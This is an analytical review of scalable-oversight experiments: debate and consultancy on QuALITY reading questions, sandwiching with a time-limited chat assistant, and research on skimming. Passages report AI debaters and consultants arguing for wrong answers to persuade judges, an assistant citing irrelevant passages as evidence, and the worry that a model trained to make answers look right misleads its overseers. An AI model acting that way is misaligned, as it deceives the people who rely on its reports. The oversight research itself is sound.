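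Results under the stricter scheme suggest that arguments may still have helped judges gauge their own uncertainty. Without arguments, the change of scheme lowered correct final judgments by 8.1 points and wrong ones by 3.8. With arguments, it lowered correct judgments by 7.5 points and wrong ones by 7.4, so judges who had read arguments were better at identifying questions they were likely to get wrong. That may only be because the arguments had caused extra mistakes, and the numbers are too small to tell.

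### Why the rebuttals might have failed

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. In five minutes, judges can read every argument and rebuttal and still search the story. In the single-turn pilot, extending the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference.

Poor writing is not a likely explanation either. The researchers read four stories and rated all the arguments about them from 1 to 10, where 10 meant they could think of no better case for that answer. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and rebuttals averaged 7.9 and 7.1. At least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were attacking.

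While rating the arguments, the researchers noticed two kinds of question. In one kind, one answer is true and another is plainly false. In the published example, a machine controls an alien ship and wants to deliver its human passengers unharmed. The options disagree about whether its masters are bounty hunters. The writer for the right answer says that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and the opposing writer replies that context suggests them. A dishonest writer is at a severe disadvantage on such questions, but the judge hardly needs a debate if they can search the story for "bounty".

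Other questions, such as the one about Si's humility or one about a story's mood, ask for an interpretation. Both answers are defensible and one is just better or more complete, so two capable writers can argue for them equally convincingly. Parrish and colleagues suspect that such questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult setting for debate. The two kinds of question leave little room for arguments to help a judge who has the story open, because the judge can check the facts directly on clear-cut questions and the opposing arguments may cancel out on interpretive ones.

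### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues got a better result with judges who saw only the parts of the story that debaters quoted and had no time limit. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve belonged to New York University's debating team, and most of the others were on the research team.

In each round both debaters wrote up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge then gave a probability for each answer, asked questions if necessary, and decided whether to continue the debate. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story.

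The comparison condition, consultancy, replaced the two debaters with a single adviser, who defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The adviser had twice as much space per round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). With samples of this size, the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. The researchers also introduced consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants had changed somewhat by then.

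When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than the humans did and often repeated quotations. When it defended a wrong answer, it convinced judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers.

The scoring in this study gave judges a reason to report their confidence honestly. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the session. Someone who continues twice and gives the right answer a probability of 90% scores −0.25, while someone who gives it 10% scores −3.42. Stopping at once with 50% for each answer scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and between −1.16 and −1.24 for the other three conditions, so only the human debates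 left judges with a better average score than stopping at once. Judges in the other conditions were right 74% to 80% of the time, but confident mistakes and long sessions pulled their average below −1.

### Do the two results conflict?

The 84% result does not reverse the earlier failures, because the experiments compared different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who already have the story and extracts from both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two opposed experts than with one expert who may be lying, and they had no condition in which judges saw only extracts.

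A judge who faces a single dishonest adviser does not see the extracts an opponent would have supplied. Michael and colleagues found that such extracts were missing in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), so the judges' problem was that one person had chosen all the quotations. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, every judge with extracts already had quotations from both sides. The 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy could therefore come largely from the extracts, in which case all three studies would support the view that evidence chosen by opposing sides helps. It is still unclear whether the arguments around that evidence add anything.

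Several differences between the designs could also have made the arguments themselves more useful:

- **Access to the story.** A judge with no story starts from roughly even odds and has to rely on the debaters. A judge who can skim it has another source of information and may pay the debaters little attention.
- **The threat of a reply.** A writer who knows the exchange will end after one rebuttal can risk a lie. A debater who may face another round at any time has more reason to be careful.
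- **Questions from the judge.** Judges could ask the debaters to deal with whatever was troubling them.
- **The people.** Experienced debaters who received feedback after each session argued against one another, and colleagues of theirs judged them. The earlier judges were online workers and freelancers.
- **The questions.** Michael and colleagues' insistence on unanimous untimed readers should have removed many questions that were a matter of interpretation. Even so, debaters rated about one in eight as arguable or wrong.

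Michael and colleagues emphasise the first three. They say the earlier judges had 90 seconds with the story, but that is true only of the single-turn study. Judges in the two-turn study had five minutes and still gained nothing from arguments, so having the story at all matters more here than how little time they had to read it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate QuALITY questions before human judges who could not see the story. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. They did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read a finished transcript, which suggests that interaction was not essential. The results also show that debate can succeed without human debaters, although earlier results with GPT-4 might have suggested otherwise.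 Khan and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 and selected its most persuasive arguments from 16 attempts.

People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. If people could guess equally well on the questions in the earlier single-turn study, then 90 seconds with the story raised accuracy by only about seven points, and the extracts raised it by nearly as much again. This comparison is rough because the questions were different.

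*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also used models as judges, on nine tasks. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, most judges did better with a debate than with neither debate nor text, but they did best when they could read the text themselves. On tasks with no hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over answering directly. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. A model can read a whole article in seconds, so these results do not show how a person would judge under time pressure. Still, as in the human results, debate helped judges who could not see the evidence and made little difference for those who could.

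Access to the story is therefore the best-supported explanation, and the threat of further rounds is less convincing than it first appears. The skill of the people and the choice of questions remain untested. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same debates to judges with five minutes of access to the story and to judges with none, and including an extracts-only condition for both groups.

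### Hidden text is a different handicap

Judges know less than the debaters whether the text is hidden from them or their time to read it is limited. But a judge with limited time can still check a particular claim against the text, while a judge without the text has to rely on software to confirm that quotations are genuine and on the opposing debater to object if they are misleading. Khan and colleagues say their results depend on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is true.

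Their set-up saves a lot of reading. Each transcript had at most 900 words, which take about four minutes to read, while the stories had a median length of around 7,000 tokens and would take more than 20 minutes. A person with five minutes per question could therefore probably read the whole debate. But nobody in that study had to finish in five minutes, and judges might do worse if they had to rush.

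No debate study since 2022 appears to have given human judges a long text and too little time to read it. Researchers still study debates about QuALITY, but in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, the judge is a model that cannot see the text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes the judge in such experiments as "artificially limited" and calls for more work with human judges.

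Newer experiments with people have mostly used other material. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, but did not improve among those who consulted a single adviser. Participants had no long text to search, and the study compared their judgments with what they had believed beforehand.

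The human experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) set a minimum time, rather than a time limit, for each turn of a debate about who was the culprit in a story. The researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a check on the story, so they would have excluded hurried judges like those Parrish and colleagues studied.

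## Does a model assistant make up for the missing time?

The judges in the debate experiments got help from two sides that disagreed, but a person reading a long document with a chatbot has only one helper and nobody to point out its mistakes. In their sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues measured how much a timed judge gains from this kind of help.

### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit because it had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies. By default, however, it imitated a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had got it.

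Cotra's answer was sandwiching, in which people less capable than the model have to reproduce the judgments of people more capable than it. For example, people who can't program would try to bring a coding model up to the standard that expert software engineers had reached with it. She expected they would need help, perhaps from other models that explain technical terms, or from splitting the problem among many people.

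In the procedure Bowman and colleagues describe, the less capable group adjusts its method until it is convinced that the method works. The experts' only role is to check the outcome after that. If they find failures, the researchers repeat the cycle with another method. The goal is a method that non-experts can get right on the first attempt, without experts to check the outcome.

The QuALITY version uses the gold labels in place of the experts. Bowman and colleagues also relaxed Cotra's proposal by letting participants talk to the model but not train it.

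### Five minutes with a chat assistant

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. It dates from 2022, so its scores are only of historical interest. The interface gave it the whole story as the first message, but not the question or the four options, so participants had to type whatever they wanted to ask.

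The five minutes started when the task opened, so they had to cover reading the question, typing, waiting for replies and any reading of the story. When time ran out, the interface submitted whichever answer the participant had selected. The instructions told participants not to read the story from start to finish, and warned that simply asking the assistant for the answer would get less than three-quarters of the questions right. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited the participants and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers.

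Each participant answered 100 randomly chosen questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. After each question, the interface showed the correct answer. A real supervisor has to decide without such feedback when a method is reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues accepted this departure from sandwiching because they wanted participants to find out which strategies worked. Participants seem to have learned little from the feedback, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work across the QuALITY and exam-question groups.

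Participants answered the assisted questions first, so any benefit from practice would have raised their unaided scores and can't explain the assistant's advantage. Tiredness could explain some of it, since they had already answered 100 questions by the time they worked alone. They had also grown used to having help. Having some participants start unaided would have shown whether the order mattered.

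### How much the assistant added

Calibration error, in the last column, measures how far stated confidence departs from accuracy, and lower is better.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Chance-corrected | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 48.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| Four people, unaided, weighted vote | 50.0% | 0.33 | 15 |
| Model alone | 59.2% | 0.46 | 7 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66.9% | 0.56 | 17 |
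| One person with the model | 76.8% | 0.69 | 7 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 86.0% | 0.81 | 11 |
| Majority of three untimed readers | 93.5% | 0.91 | – |

For the best-of-20 result, the model wrote 20 versions of its reasoning. A second model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, picked one, and the first model used that reasoning to answer.

The assistant raised a single person's accuracy by 28 points. A single untimed reader in QuALITY scored 91.2%, so the assistant made up about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the time limit. With voting, it made up more than four-fifths of the difference between the unaided group and the untimed majority.

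With the assistant, the participants beat the model's best result by 10 points, so they also contributed a good deal themselves. The comparison is slightly uneven because the model answered the full validation set and the participants answered a sample of 100, which may have been easier. But all four participants scored above 71%, so the lead doesn't depend on one strong participant.

The vote gave more weight to confident people. If someone chose an answer with 80% confidence, the researchers gave that answer a probability of 0.80 and split the rest equally among the other three options, at 0.067 each. They then multiplied the four people's probabilities for each option and took the option with the highest product. One person who was 80% confident would outvote two people who agreed on another answer with 42% confidence each, if the fourth had no preference.

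Voting added nine points when people had the assistant but only about one when they did not. Assisted participants probably asked the model different things and so made different mistakes, which a vote can correct. Unaided participants may have searched for the same words and missed the same passages. Four people with five minutes each had enough time between them to read an average story once, but nobody asked them to read different parts.

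### Confident mistakes

Participants rated their confidence at 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% or 100%. When they worked alone, their confidence averaged 38% and their accuracy was 48.6%, so they underrated themselves by about 11 points. With the assistant, their average confidence of 75% was close to their accuracy of 76.8%.

To calculate calibration error, Bowman and colleagues grouped answers by confidence level and compared each level with the share of its answers that were right. If 39% of the answers at the 42% level are right, the error at that level is 3 points. They averaged the errors over the five levels. For individuals, the average error fell from 17 points without the assistant to 7 with it.

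A more serious problem was that the group vote was overconfident. On 89 of the 100 assisted questions, the combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 88% of those answers were right, which is about 11 mistakes where one would be expected. The group made 14 mistakes in all, so a supervisor who rechecked only the 11 questions with lower confidence would have found about three of them. Multiplying probabilities assumes that the four people judged independently, but they had all consulted the same model and could have picked up the same false claim.

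The confident mistake that Bowman and colleagues publish is on an exam question about which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked the model about two of the options in separate true-or-false questions, resetting the conversation in between so that the model could not see its earlier reply. Both times the model rejected authoritarian leadership, the correct answer, and the participant chose democratic leadership. A reset can expose inconsistent answers, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. On a QuALITY question, the participant can at least search the story to check the model's answer.

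### Asking for quotations

The QuALITY participants searched the story. One described asking a question and then requesting a passage that contained the answer, which let them check the assistant's claim. A paraphrase could also help if it mentioned a distinctive term such as "radium gun", because the participant could search for the term and read the text around it. Participants also built facts they had already confirmed into their questions, for instance by asking why Maitland was not at the party instead of whether he was there.

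These methods worked better for facts than for interpretation. The assistant was more likely to invent things or overinterpret weak hints when asked about a story's message. Parrish and colleagues had noticed a similar difference in their debates.

In one published conversation, the question asks what Dennis, a space patrol captain, lost besides money by spending a night in a pleasure palace called the Jovian Chamber. The assistant replied that the visit had distracted him from his duties and let a pirate escape, but the passage it quoted as evidence was about a dancer and a letter from his girlfriend. When asked whether Dennis was ever mugged, it said yes but described a space battle. It also said that the chamber's drugs were highly addictive, which supported a wrong option in which Dennis goes into rehab. The participant asked directly about rehab, learned that there was none, and chose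 the right answer, which was that Dennis missed the call to capture the pirate, was disciplined by his employer and lost his girlfriend. Although several replies were poor, the participant found the answer by testing the details of each option.

The time limit also restricted how thoroughly participants could question the assistant. Participants with exam questions, who had no limit, averaged 10.9 turns and two resets per question. With QuALITY, participants averaged 6.3 turns and reset only about one conversation in ten, although the instructions warned that the assistant tended to stick to its mistakes. They also rarely tested each option as a separate true-or-false question, which the exam group had found helpful.

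The assistant helped far more than the ready-made extracts that Parrish and colleagues gave their judges. Extracts raised the chance-corrected score from about 0.34 to 0.46, while the assistant raised it from 0.31 to 0.69. The difference isn't all due to the assistant, because the judges given extracts had less time and faced an especially tempting wrong option. But it also seems important that participants could request a second quotation when the first was useless, and that the assistant was not defending a wrong answer, as one of the two writers always was. A model that has learned to make its answers look right would be a less safe source of quotations.

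### The participant who did not need help

The results above exclude the fifth participant, who scored 89% unaided. Chance can't explain that score, because someone with a true success rate of 49% would nearly always score between about 39% and 59% on 100 questions.

Bowman and colleagues excluded this person because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply, and this one had outscored the model at its best. They could not completely rule out cheating, but they suspected from their other dealings with the participant that he or she was a talented speed-reader. They also excluded one of the five people who answered exam questions, who had scored 84% unaided while the others averaged 57%.

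With the fifth person included, the unaided average on QuALITY is

(4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 = 56.7%

which is nearly as high as the model's 59.2% when it answered without written-out reasoning. Bowman and colleagues do not report how the person did with the assistant. If the score was again 89%, the assisted average would be 79.2% and the gain about 23 points instead of 28. Even if the assistant had pulled this person down to 70%, the average gain would be about 19 points. The exclusion therefore makes the benefit look larger, but it did not create it.

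More seriously, the results no longer show what happens when a capable reader gets an unreliable assistant. Such a reader has little to gain and may waste time on the assistant's mistakes. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing the best performers makes it harder to see cases where assistance fails. A group of five is also too small to show whether readers this capable are rare.

They also question how far the result would carry over to more capable systems. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect had some training on the task, but oversight matters most when people ask a model for something unlike its training. The model may also have had relevant information that participants' questions didn't bring out. If a newer model answers QuALITY questions as well as untimed readers do, its performance no longer falls between that of timed and untimed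 readers, and an experimenter would need harder questions or longer texts to restore the gap.

### Newer experiments with long documents

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model, a strict time limit and an unaided group. Several 2026 studies cover parts of it, but the models they name, GPT-4o and Llama 3, were already well behind the strongest by then.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied both the time limit and access to a chatbot in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to play a city councillor deciding whether to accept a polluting company's offer to deal with contaminated water. Participants had seven documents of uneven reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. Some participants could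 use the chatbot, which was based on GPT-4o, throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began without it. With 30 minutes, the pattern tended to reverse, and people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. An assistant may therefore be most useful when time is short, as it was for Bowman and colleagues' participants. But the essay score mainly counted valid arguments, references to documents and judgments of their trustworthiness, so it did not measure whether people reached a correct answer. The chatbot was also unusually reliable. The researchers never saw it misrepresent a document in testing, so participants had few errors to catch.

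A much longer text can leave readers short of time even without a time limit. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) gave 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. Each person had an assistant that retrieved five passages for every query and passed them to one of three Llama 3 models. Participants spent about 25 minutes on the task. At 250 words a page, the manual would take seven hours to read, so they could have read about 6% of it in that time.

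Whichever model the assistant used, people working with it scored higher than it did when given each question once. Most began by pasting in the question. When that failed, they split it into smaller questions, added context, or found a relevant passage themselves and gave it to the assistant. As in the 2022 experiment, people got more out of the model by persisting. However, nobody worked without the assistant, so the study can't show how much of the missing reading time the assistant made up for.

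Participants did worst on a question about how long an aeroplane takes to turn around at the standard rate. The assistant often returned the time for a full circle, and participants copied it without noticing that turning around takes only half a circle. In some cases the text in front of them gave the figure as the time for 360 degrees. Checking the quotation against the source would not have prevented this error, because the quotation was accurate but answered a different question.

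Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentLens*, measured reading time instead of limiting it. Sixteen people without legal training each read two 14-page Chinese court judgments, one as an ordinary PDF and the other in JudgmentLens, a reading program with AI-generated summaries, timelines and explanations linked to the text. They answered five questions about each judgment. The program cut the average time by 29%, from 14.7 to 10.4 minutes. Comprehension scores rose from 7.75 to 8.81 out of 10, but with so few people the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.073 after correction for multiple tests).

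The participants' own ratings of their understanding rose more clearly, from 3.95 to 5.45 on a seven-point scale. They may have understood more than five questions could measure, or the tidy presentation may have made them feel they understood more. The researchers had checked the generated material against the judgments beforehand, so the 29% saving applies to an assistant whose main errors someone else had already spent time removing.

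The same 16 people then had five to eight minutes to explore a third judgment with the PDF and the chatbot DeepSeek. They saw the test questions only afterwards, when they could reread the conversation but not add to it. Chen and colleagues treat this part as exploratory because the chatbot always came last and with a different case. Several participants said they had not known what to ask. One said that without having already read similar cases, they would have been "like a headless fly". QuALITY participants start with a question and four possible answers, each of which suggests something to look for, but a supervisor checking a long report for problems may have no such starting point.

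## How much does more time help?

Readers given 45 seconds with a QuALITY text got about half the questions right, while untimed readers got about nine in ten, so more time must help at some point. It is hard to say where the improvement begins because researchers have rarely given comparable people the same kind of question under different time limits. A pilot for the single-turn debate study came closest.

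### Sixty, ninety and 120 seconds

While the writers in that study were still producing arguments, Parrish and colleagues had a smaller group of Mechanical Turk workers judge the arguments, mainly to calculate the writers' bonuses. The judges started with a 60-second limit. Several who saw arguments said they didn't have time to read them, so in the second round the researchers allowed 90 seconds on half the questions. In the third round they allowed 90 seconds on half and 120 on the rest.

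Raising the time limit from 60 to 90 seconds improved judges' accuracy very slightly, and judges tended to be slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the story, and so had to do all the searching themselves.

The pilot covered a narrow range of time limits, with a maximum of 120 seconds. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 6% of an average QuALITY text in 60 seconds and 12% in 120.

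The pilot judges had also already shown they could work fast. They had scored above 85% on questions about a 3,500-word passage, then done timed trial tasks. To be hired, they had to beat chance in at least two of the three conditions and miss no more than one catch question. This would have screened out many people who struggle under a short limit, and who may gain the most from a longer one.

Many judges probably didn't use the extra time. In the main experiment, the median judge submitted well before the 90-second limit, and raising the limit to 120 seconds makes no difference to someone who submits after 57.

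The pay gave them a reason to hurry. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, which Parrish and colleagues estimate at $16.40 an hour for someone who is right 65% of the time and spends 90 seconds on each question. At that rate, 30 seconds of work is worth about 13.7 cents. Spending another 30 seconds on the same question pays better than moving on only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least

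0.137 / 0.40 = 0.34

or 34 percentage points. Hardly any extra half-minute of searching would do that. As long as more questions were waiting, a judge who wanted to earn well should have submitted early, so the pilot says little about what people could do with two minutes if they used them.

### Time taken and time allowed

Parrish and colleagues also compared each judge's average time per question with that judge's average accuracy and found no correlation. This doesn't show that time is unimportant, because the judges chose when to stop, and their reasons for stopping were closely related to how well they were doing.

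Suppose one question is about who received a gold watch and another is about the mood of the story. A judge can search for "watch", find the sentence in 20 seconds and submit the right answer. On the question about mood, the same judge may search for the full 90 seconds and then guess wrong. The slower answer is the wrong one, even though stopping after 20 seconds would not have improved it.

Comparing different people can also hide the benefit of more time. Some people are slow because they are careful, some are fast because they search well, and some are fast because they don't much care. These differences can cancel out and leave no correlation between time and accuracy, even if everyone would do better with more time.

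The judges differed in ability. People who were more accurate with the story alone also tended to be more accurate with extracts (r = 0.30) and with extracts and arguments (r = 0.43). Judges also improved with practice, by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten. These differences would make a benefit from 30 more seconds hard to see unless the experimenter assigned the time limits at random. The experimenter would also need to make people use the time, for example by paying much more for right answers or by not accepting an answer until the time is up.

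### From 45 seconds to no limit

Without such an experiment, comparing separate studies is the only way to cover a wider range of time limits. The table compares results for people who had the text but no extracts, arguments or assistant. The 45-second and untimed figures come from QuALITY, the 90-second figures from the single-turn debate study, and the five-minute figure from the unaided participants in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

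| Time limit | Options | Readable share | Accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds (40 with the text) | 4 | 4% | 48.2% | 0.31 |
| 90 seconds | 2 | 9% | 62.5% to 70.2% | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | at most 31% | 48.6% | 0.31 |
| None | 4 | 100% | 91.2% | 0.88 |

The readable shares assume a reading speed of 240 words a minute and a text of 3,900 words. The five-minute share is a maximum because the five minutes included the time participants spent reading the question.

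Between the first row and the third, the time with the text increases more than sevenfold, but the corrected score doesn't change. The score then nearly triples once people can read to the end. Taken at face value, the table suggests that extra time doesn't help until people have enough to read the whole text.

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose that a quick search answers 31% of the questions under any limit, and that each of the other questions depends on information in n separate places. A person who reads 31% of the text (the two figures are the same by coincidence) has covered any one place with probability 0.31. If the places are scattered at random, the chance of having covered all of them is 0.31 to the power n, so

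corrected score = 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.31ⁿ

If each question depended on one place in the text, the score after five minutes, corrected for guessing, would be 0.52, or 64% of four-option questions right. With two places it would be 0.38, or 53%, and with three it would be 0.33, or 50%. The participants got 48.6% right, which is closest to the three-place figure. A reader who finishes the text has covered every place, however many there are, so most of the improvement would come near the end.

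The calculation is crude, because people don't choose where to look at random and can look at a sentence without realizing that it matters. It does show that a nearly flat stretch followed by a steep rise would not be surprising. But the stretch may not really be flat, because the rows of the table differ in much more than time.

The scores come from different people, and QuALITY's timed readers had far more practice. The four people with five minutes scored nine points higher than those readers did in their first round, but ten points lower than they did in their last. Whether the extra four minutes seem to help or hurt therefore depends on which round is used for comparison.

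Participants' incentives also differed between the studies. Each right answer earned 20 cents in QuALITY, 40 cents in the 90-second study, and nothing in the five-minute study. The five-minute study's instructions also discouraged the steady reading that the calculation above assumes.

The questions also differed. QuALITY's 48.2% figure covers some questions that later failed validation, while the five-minute group answered only questions that had passed. The 90-second group faced an especially tempting wrong option, and the correction for guessing can't account for that.

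Finally, the five-minute figure leaves out the participant who scored 89% unaided. Including that person would raise the corrected score to 0.42, so whether the curve is flat or rising depends on whether one of the five participants is counted. The other four gave 400 answers in total, so the margin of error would be about five points either way even if people did not differ from one another.

The debate studies allow a second comparison, between judges who had 90 seconds and judges who had five minutes with the story and extracts from both sides. With 90 seconds, about 73% were right, a corrected score of 0.46. With five minutes and the simpler bonus scheme, 74.8% were right and 7.7% abstained. Counting each abstention as half a right answer gives 78.7%, or 0.57 after correction. More time does go with better answers here, but the researchers had chosen the five-minute judges more carefully,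 which could account for the whole difference.

On this evidence, five minutes does not bring an ordinary reader close to the untimed level. Readers given five minutes could score ten points higher than those given 45 seconds, or no higher at all. Most of the improvement must come between five minutes and the roughly 16 minutes it takes to read an average text, but none of these studies tested a limit in that range.

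### What people take in when they skim

Psychologists have studied hurried reading for much longer, but their participants usually read the text before seeing the questions. These readers can't search for a keyword, and they have to decide what is worth reading without knowing what they will need.

*Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) reports the experiment closest to giving readers five minutes with a QuALITY text. Duggan and Payne gave 32 students two articles adapted from *Scientific American*, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, each just over 3,000 words long. Students had a little over five minutes per article, enough to read about 40% of it at 240 words a minute. Each student skimmed one article with all 11 pages available. For the other, they could open only the first or second half, which they read straight through at normal speed.

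The students then judged 54 statements about the whole article as true or false. The statements covered important ideas, minor details, and inferences that the article supported but did not spell out. After skimming, students were better at telling true from false statements of important ideas than after reading half the article. They were not significantly better on details or inferences.

A simple explanation is that skimmers saw more of the text. The test covered all 11 pages, and skimmers opened about nine of them, so they had at least glimpsed most of the subjects that came up. A student who read only pages 1 to 5 missed pages 6 to 11 entirely. The result also fits the idea that skimmers pass over what doesn't matter, but that explanation is less simple.

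A second experiment supports the simpler explanation. This time the students in the comparison condition could see either the first or the second half of every paragraph, with rows of Xs covering the rest. They too got something from every page, and skimmers, who chose freely what to read, no longer had a significant advantage over them.

Duggan and Payne tracked the skimmers' eye movements in the second experiment. The students often glanced over a whole page before starting to read it. They spent more time on the first half of a paragraph than on the second, more on paragraphs near the top of a page, and more on early pages than on late ones. Nearly all of them went through the pages in order.

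The researchers explain this pattern as satisficing, or settling for what is good enough instead of looking for the best. The reader continues with a paragraph while it yields new information at an acceptable rate, then skips to the start of the next one. With less time, the reader should set a higher standard and leave sooner. The strategy works if the opening of a paragraph is a good guide to the rest, as it often is in a magazine article.

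Skimming is likely to work less well for the science-fiction stories that make up most of QuALITY. A paragraph in a story can open with small talk and end with a betrayal, and the last pages, which a skimmer who runs short of time reads least, may change the meaning of everything before them.

In the first experiment, students were also more inclined to call a statement true after skimming, whether it was true or not. Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may think they have understood more than they have. A judge with the same tendency would too readily accept a model's wrong answer if it mentioned the right characters and sounded like the story.

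Earlier experiments found even less benefit from skimming. Duggan and Payne describe four by Michael Masson from 1982, in which people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds. As speed increased, memory for important ideas, details and inferences got worse by about the same amount. If skimmers had picked out the important parts, their memory for those should have held up better. Duggan and Payne object that such short texts give readers little room to choose what to read, since they can't tell much about a part of the text before reading it. They also point out that scores for important ideas started higher, so equal drops in score may not be comparable.

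Two later papers found that readers adapt sensibly to time pressure. Duggan and Payne, in *Skim reading by satisficing*, analysed the eye movements again and concluded that readers could direct their attention to the most important information, and that this improved their memory for the text. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne (2012), in *Adaptive browsing*, gave people several texts on one subject and too little time to read them all. When time was shorter, people spent a larger share of it on the easier texts, and when they had a more demanding goal, they moved towards the harder ones. However, the experiment with half-paragraphs suggests that the benefit of adapting can be small.

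Reading everything faster does not solve the problem of limited time either. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They consider it unlikely that people can double or triple their reading speed from about 250 words a minute and still understand a text as well. Skimming gives moderate comprehension, which may be enough for some purposes. Chen (1986) displayed texts at 300 and 600 words a minute in *Effects of reading span and textual coherence on rapid-sequential reading*, and people remembered both the meaning and the wording better at the slower rate.

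This research casts some doubt on the suspicion that the participant excluded from the five-minute study was a speed-reader. To finish the average story in time, the person would have had to read at a speed just above the range described as unlikely in the review. They were probably very good at finding the right part of a story.

A timed reader knows the question and can search for its terms, unlike the students in these experiments. If the search fails, the reader has to skim, and can expect to pick up the main ideas but little of the detail or the implications.

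### Fifteen minutes with a document of 50,000 words

A longer time limit doesn't let people read a larger share of a text if the text's length grows faster than the limit. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 four-option questions about documents that people had read or used, such as novels, financial reports, software manuals and collections of code. The median document has 54,000 words, about 14 times as many as an average QuALITY text, and would take nearly four hours to read.

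The human scores come from the people who reviewed the questions. The researchers recruited 97 annotators who held or were studying for degrees at top universities, and selected 24 of them as experts by subject and year of study. A reviewer opened the document, started a clock and tried to answer, using the search function if it helped. After 15 minutes, the reviewer could choose "I don't know the answer". This limit was softer than QuALITY's because the document stayed available and reviewers could keep working.

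Reviewers answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, which is a score of 0.38 after correction for guessing. They chose "I don't know" for 8%. Counting 25% of those as correct, as expected from blind guessing, raises accuracy to 55.7% and the corrected score to 0.41. In 15 minutes a person can read 3,600 words, about 7% of the median document. At least by these figures, the reviewers did slightly better than QuALITY's timed readers with a similarly small share of the text.

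The 53.7% is too low in one respect. If a reviewer found the right answer within three minutes, Bai and colleagues considered the question too easy and sent it back to its writer. Quick right answers therefore dropped out of the results, while quick wrong answers stayed in. Reviewers rejected 7% of submissions for this reason and another 8% for other faults. Had the quick right answers counted, accuracy would have been about

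(0.85 × 0.537 + 0.07) / 0.92 = 0.57

so the rule probably cost the reviewers three or four points. Writers could also earn a bonus of half their basic fee for questions that defeated the reviewer for ten minutes and at least two of three language models, which gave them much the same motive as QuALITY's writers.

The table shows some of the tasks. The readable share is the fraction of the median document that a person could read in the median time, again at 240 words a minute.

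| Task | Questions | Median length in words | Median time | Readable share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past chats between a user and an assistant | 19 | 77,000 | 6.5 min | 2% | 89% |
| Putting the events of a novel in order | 20 | 96,000 | 9.4 min | 2% | 75% |
| Translating an unfamiliar language from a vocabulary book | 20 | 132,000 | 5.4 min | 1% | 75% |
| Solving a detective novel | 22 | 70,000 | 9.3 min | 3% | 64% |
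| One legal document | 19 | 15,000 | 13.1 min | 21% | 53% |
| One academic text | 44 | 14,000 | 7.3 min | 13% | 50% |
| Computer code | 50 | 167,000 | 6.4 min | 1% | 44% |
| Several financial reports | 15 | 129,000 | 7.0 min | 1% | 40% |
| Several academic texts | 50 | 27,000 | 6.1 min | 5% | 22% |
| Several government reports | 23 | 89,000 | 6.0 min | 2% | 22% |

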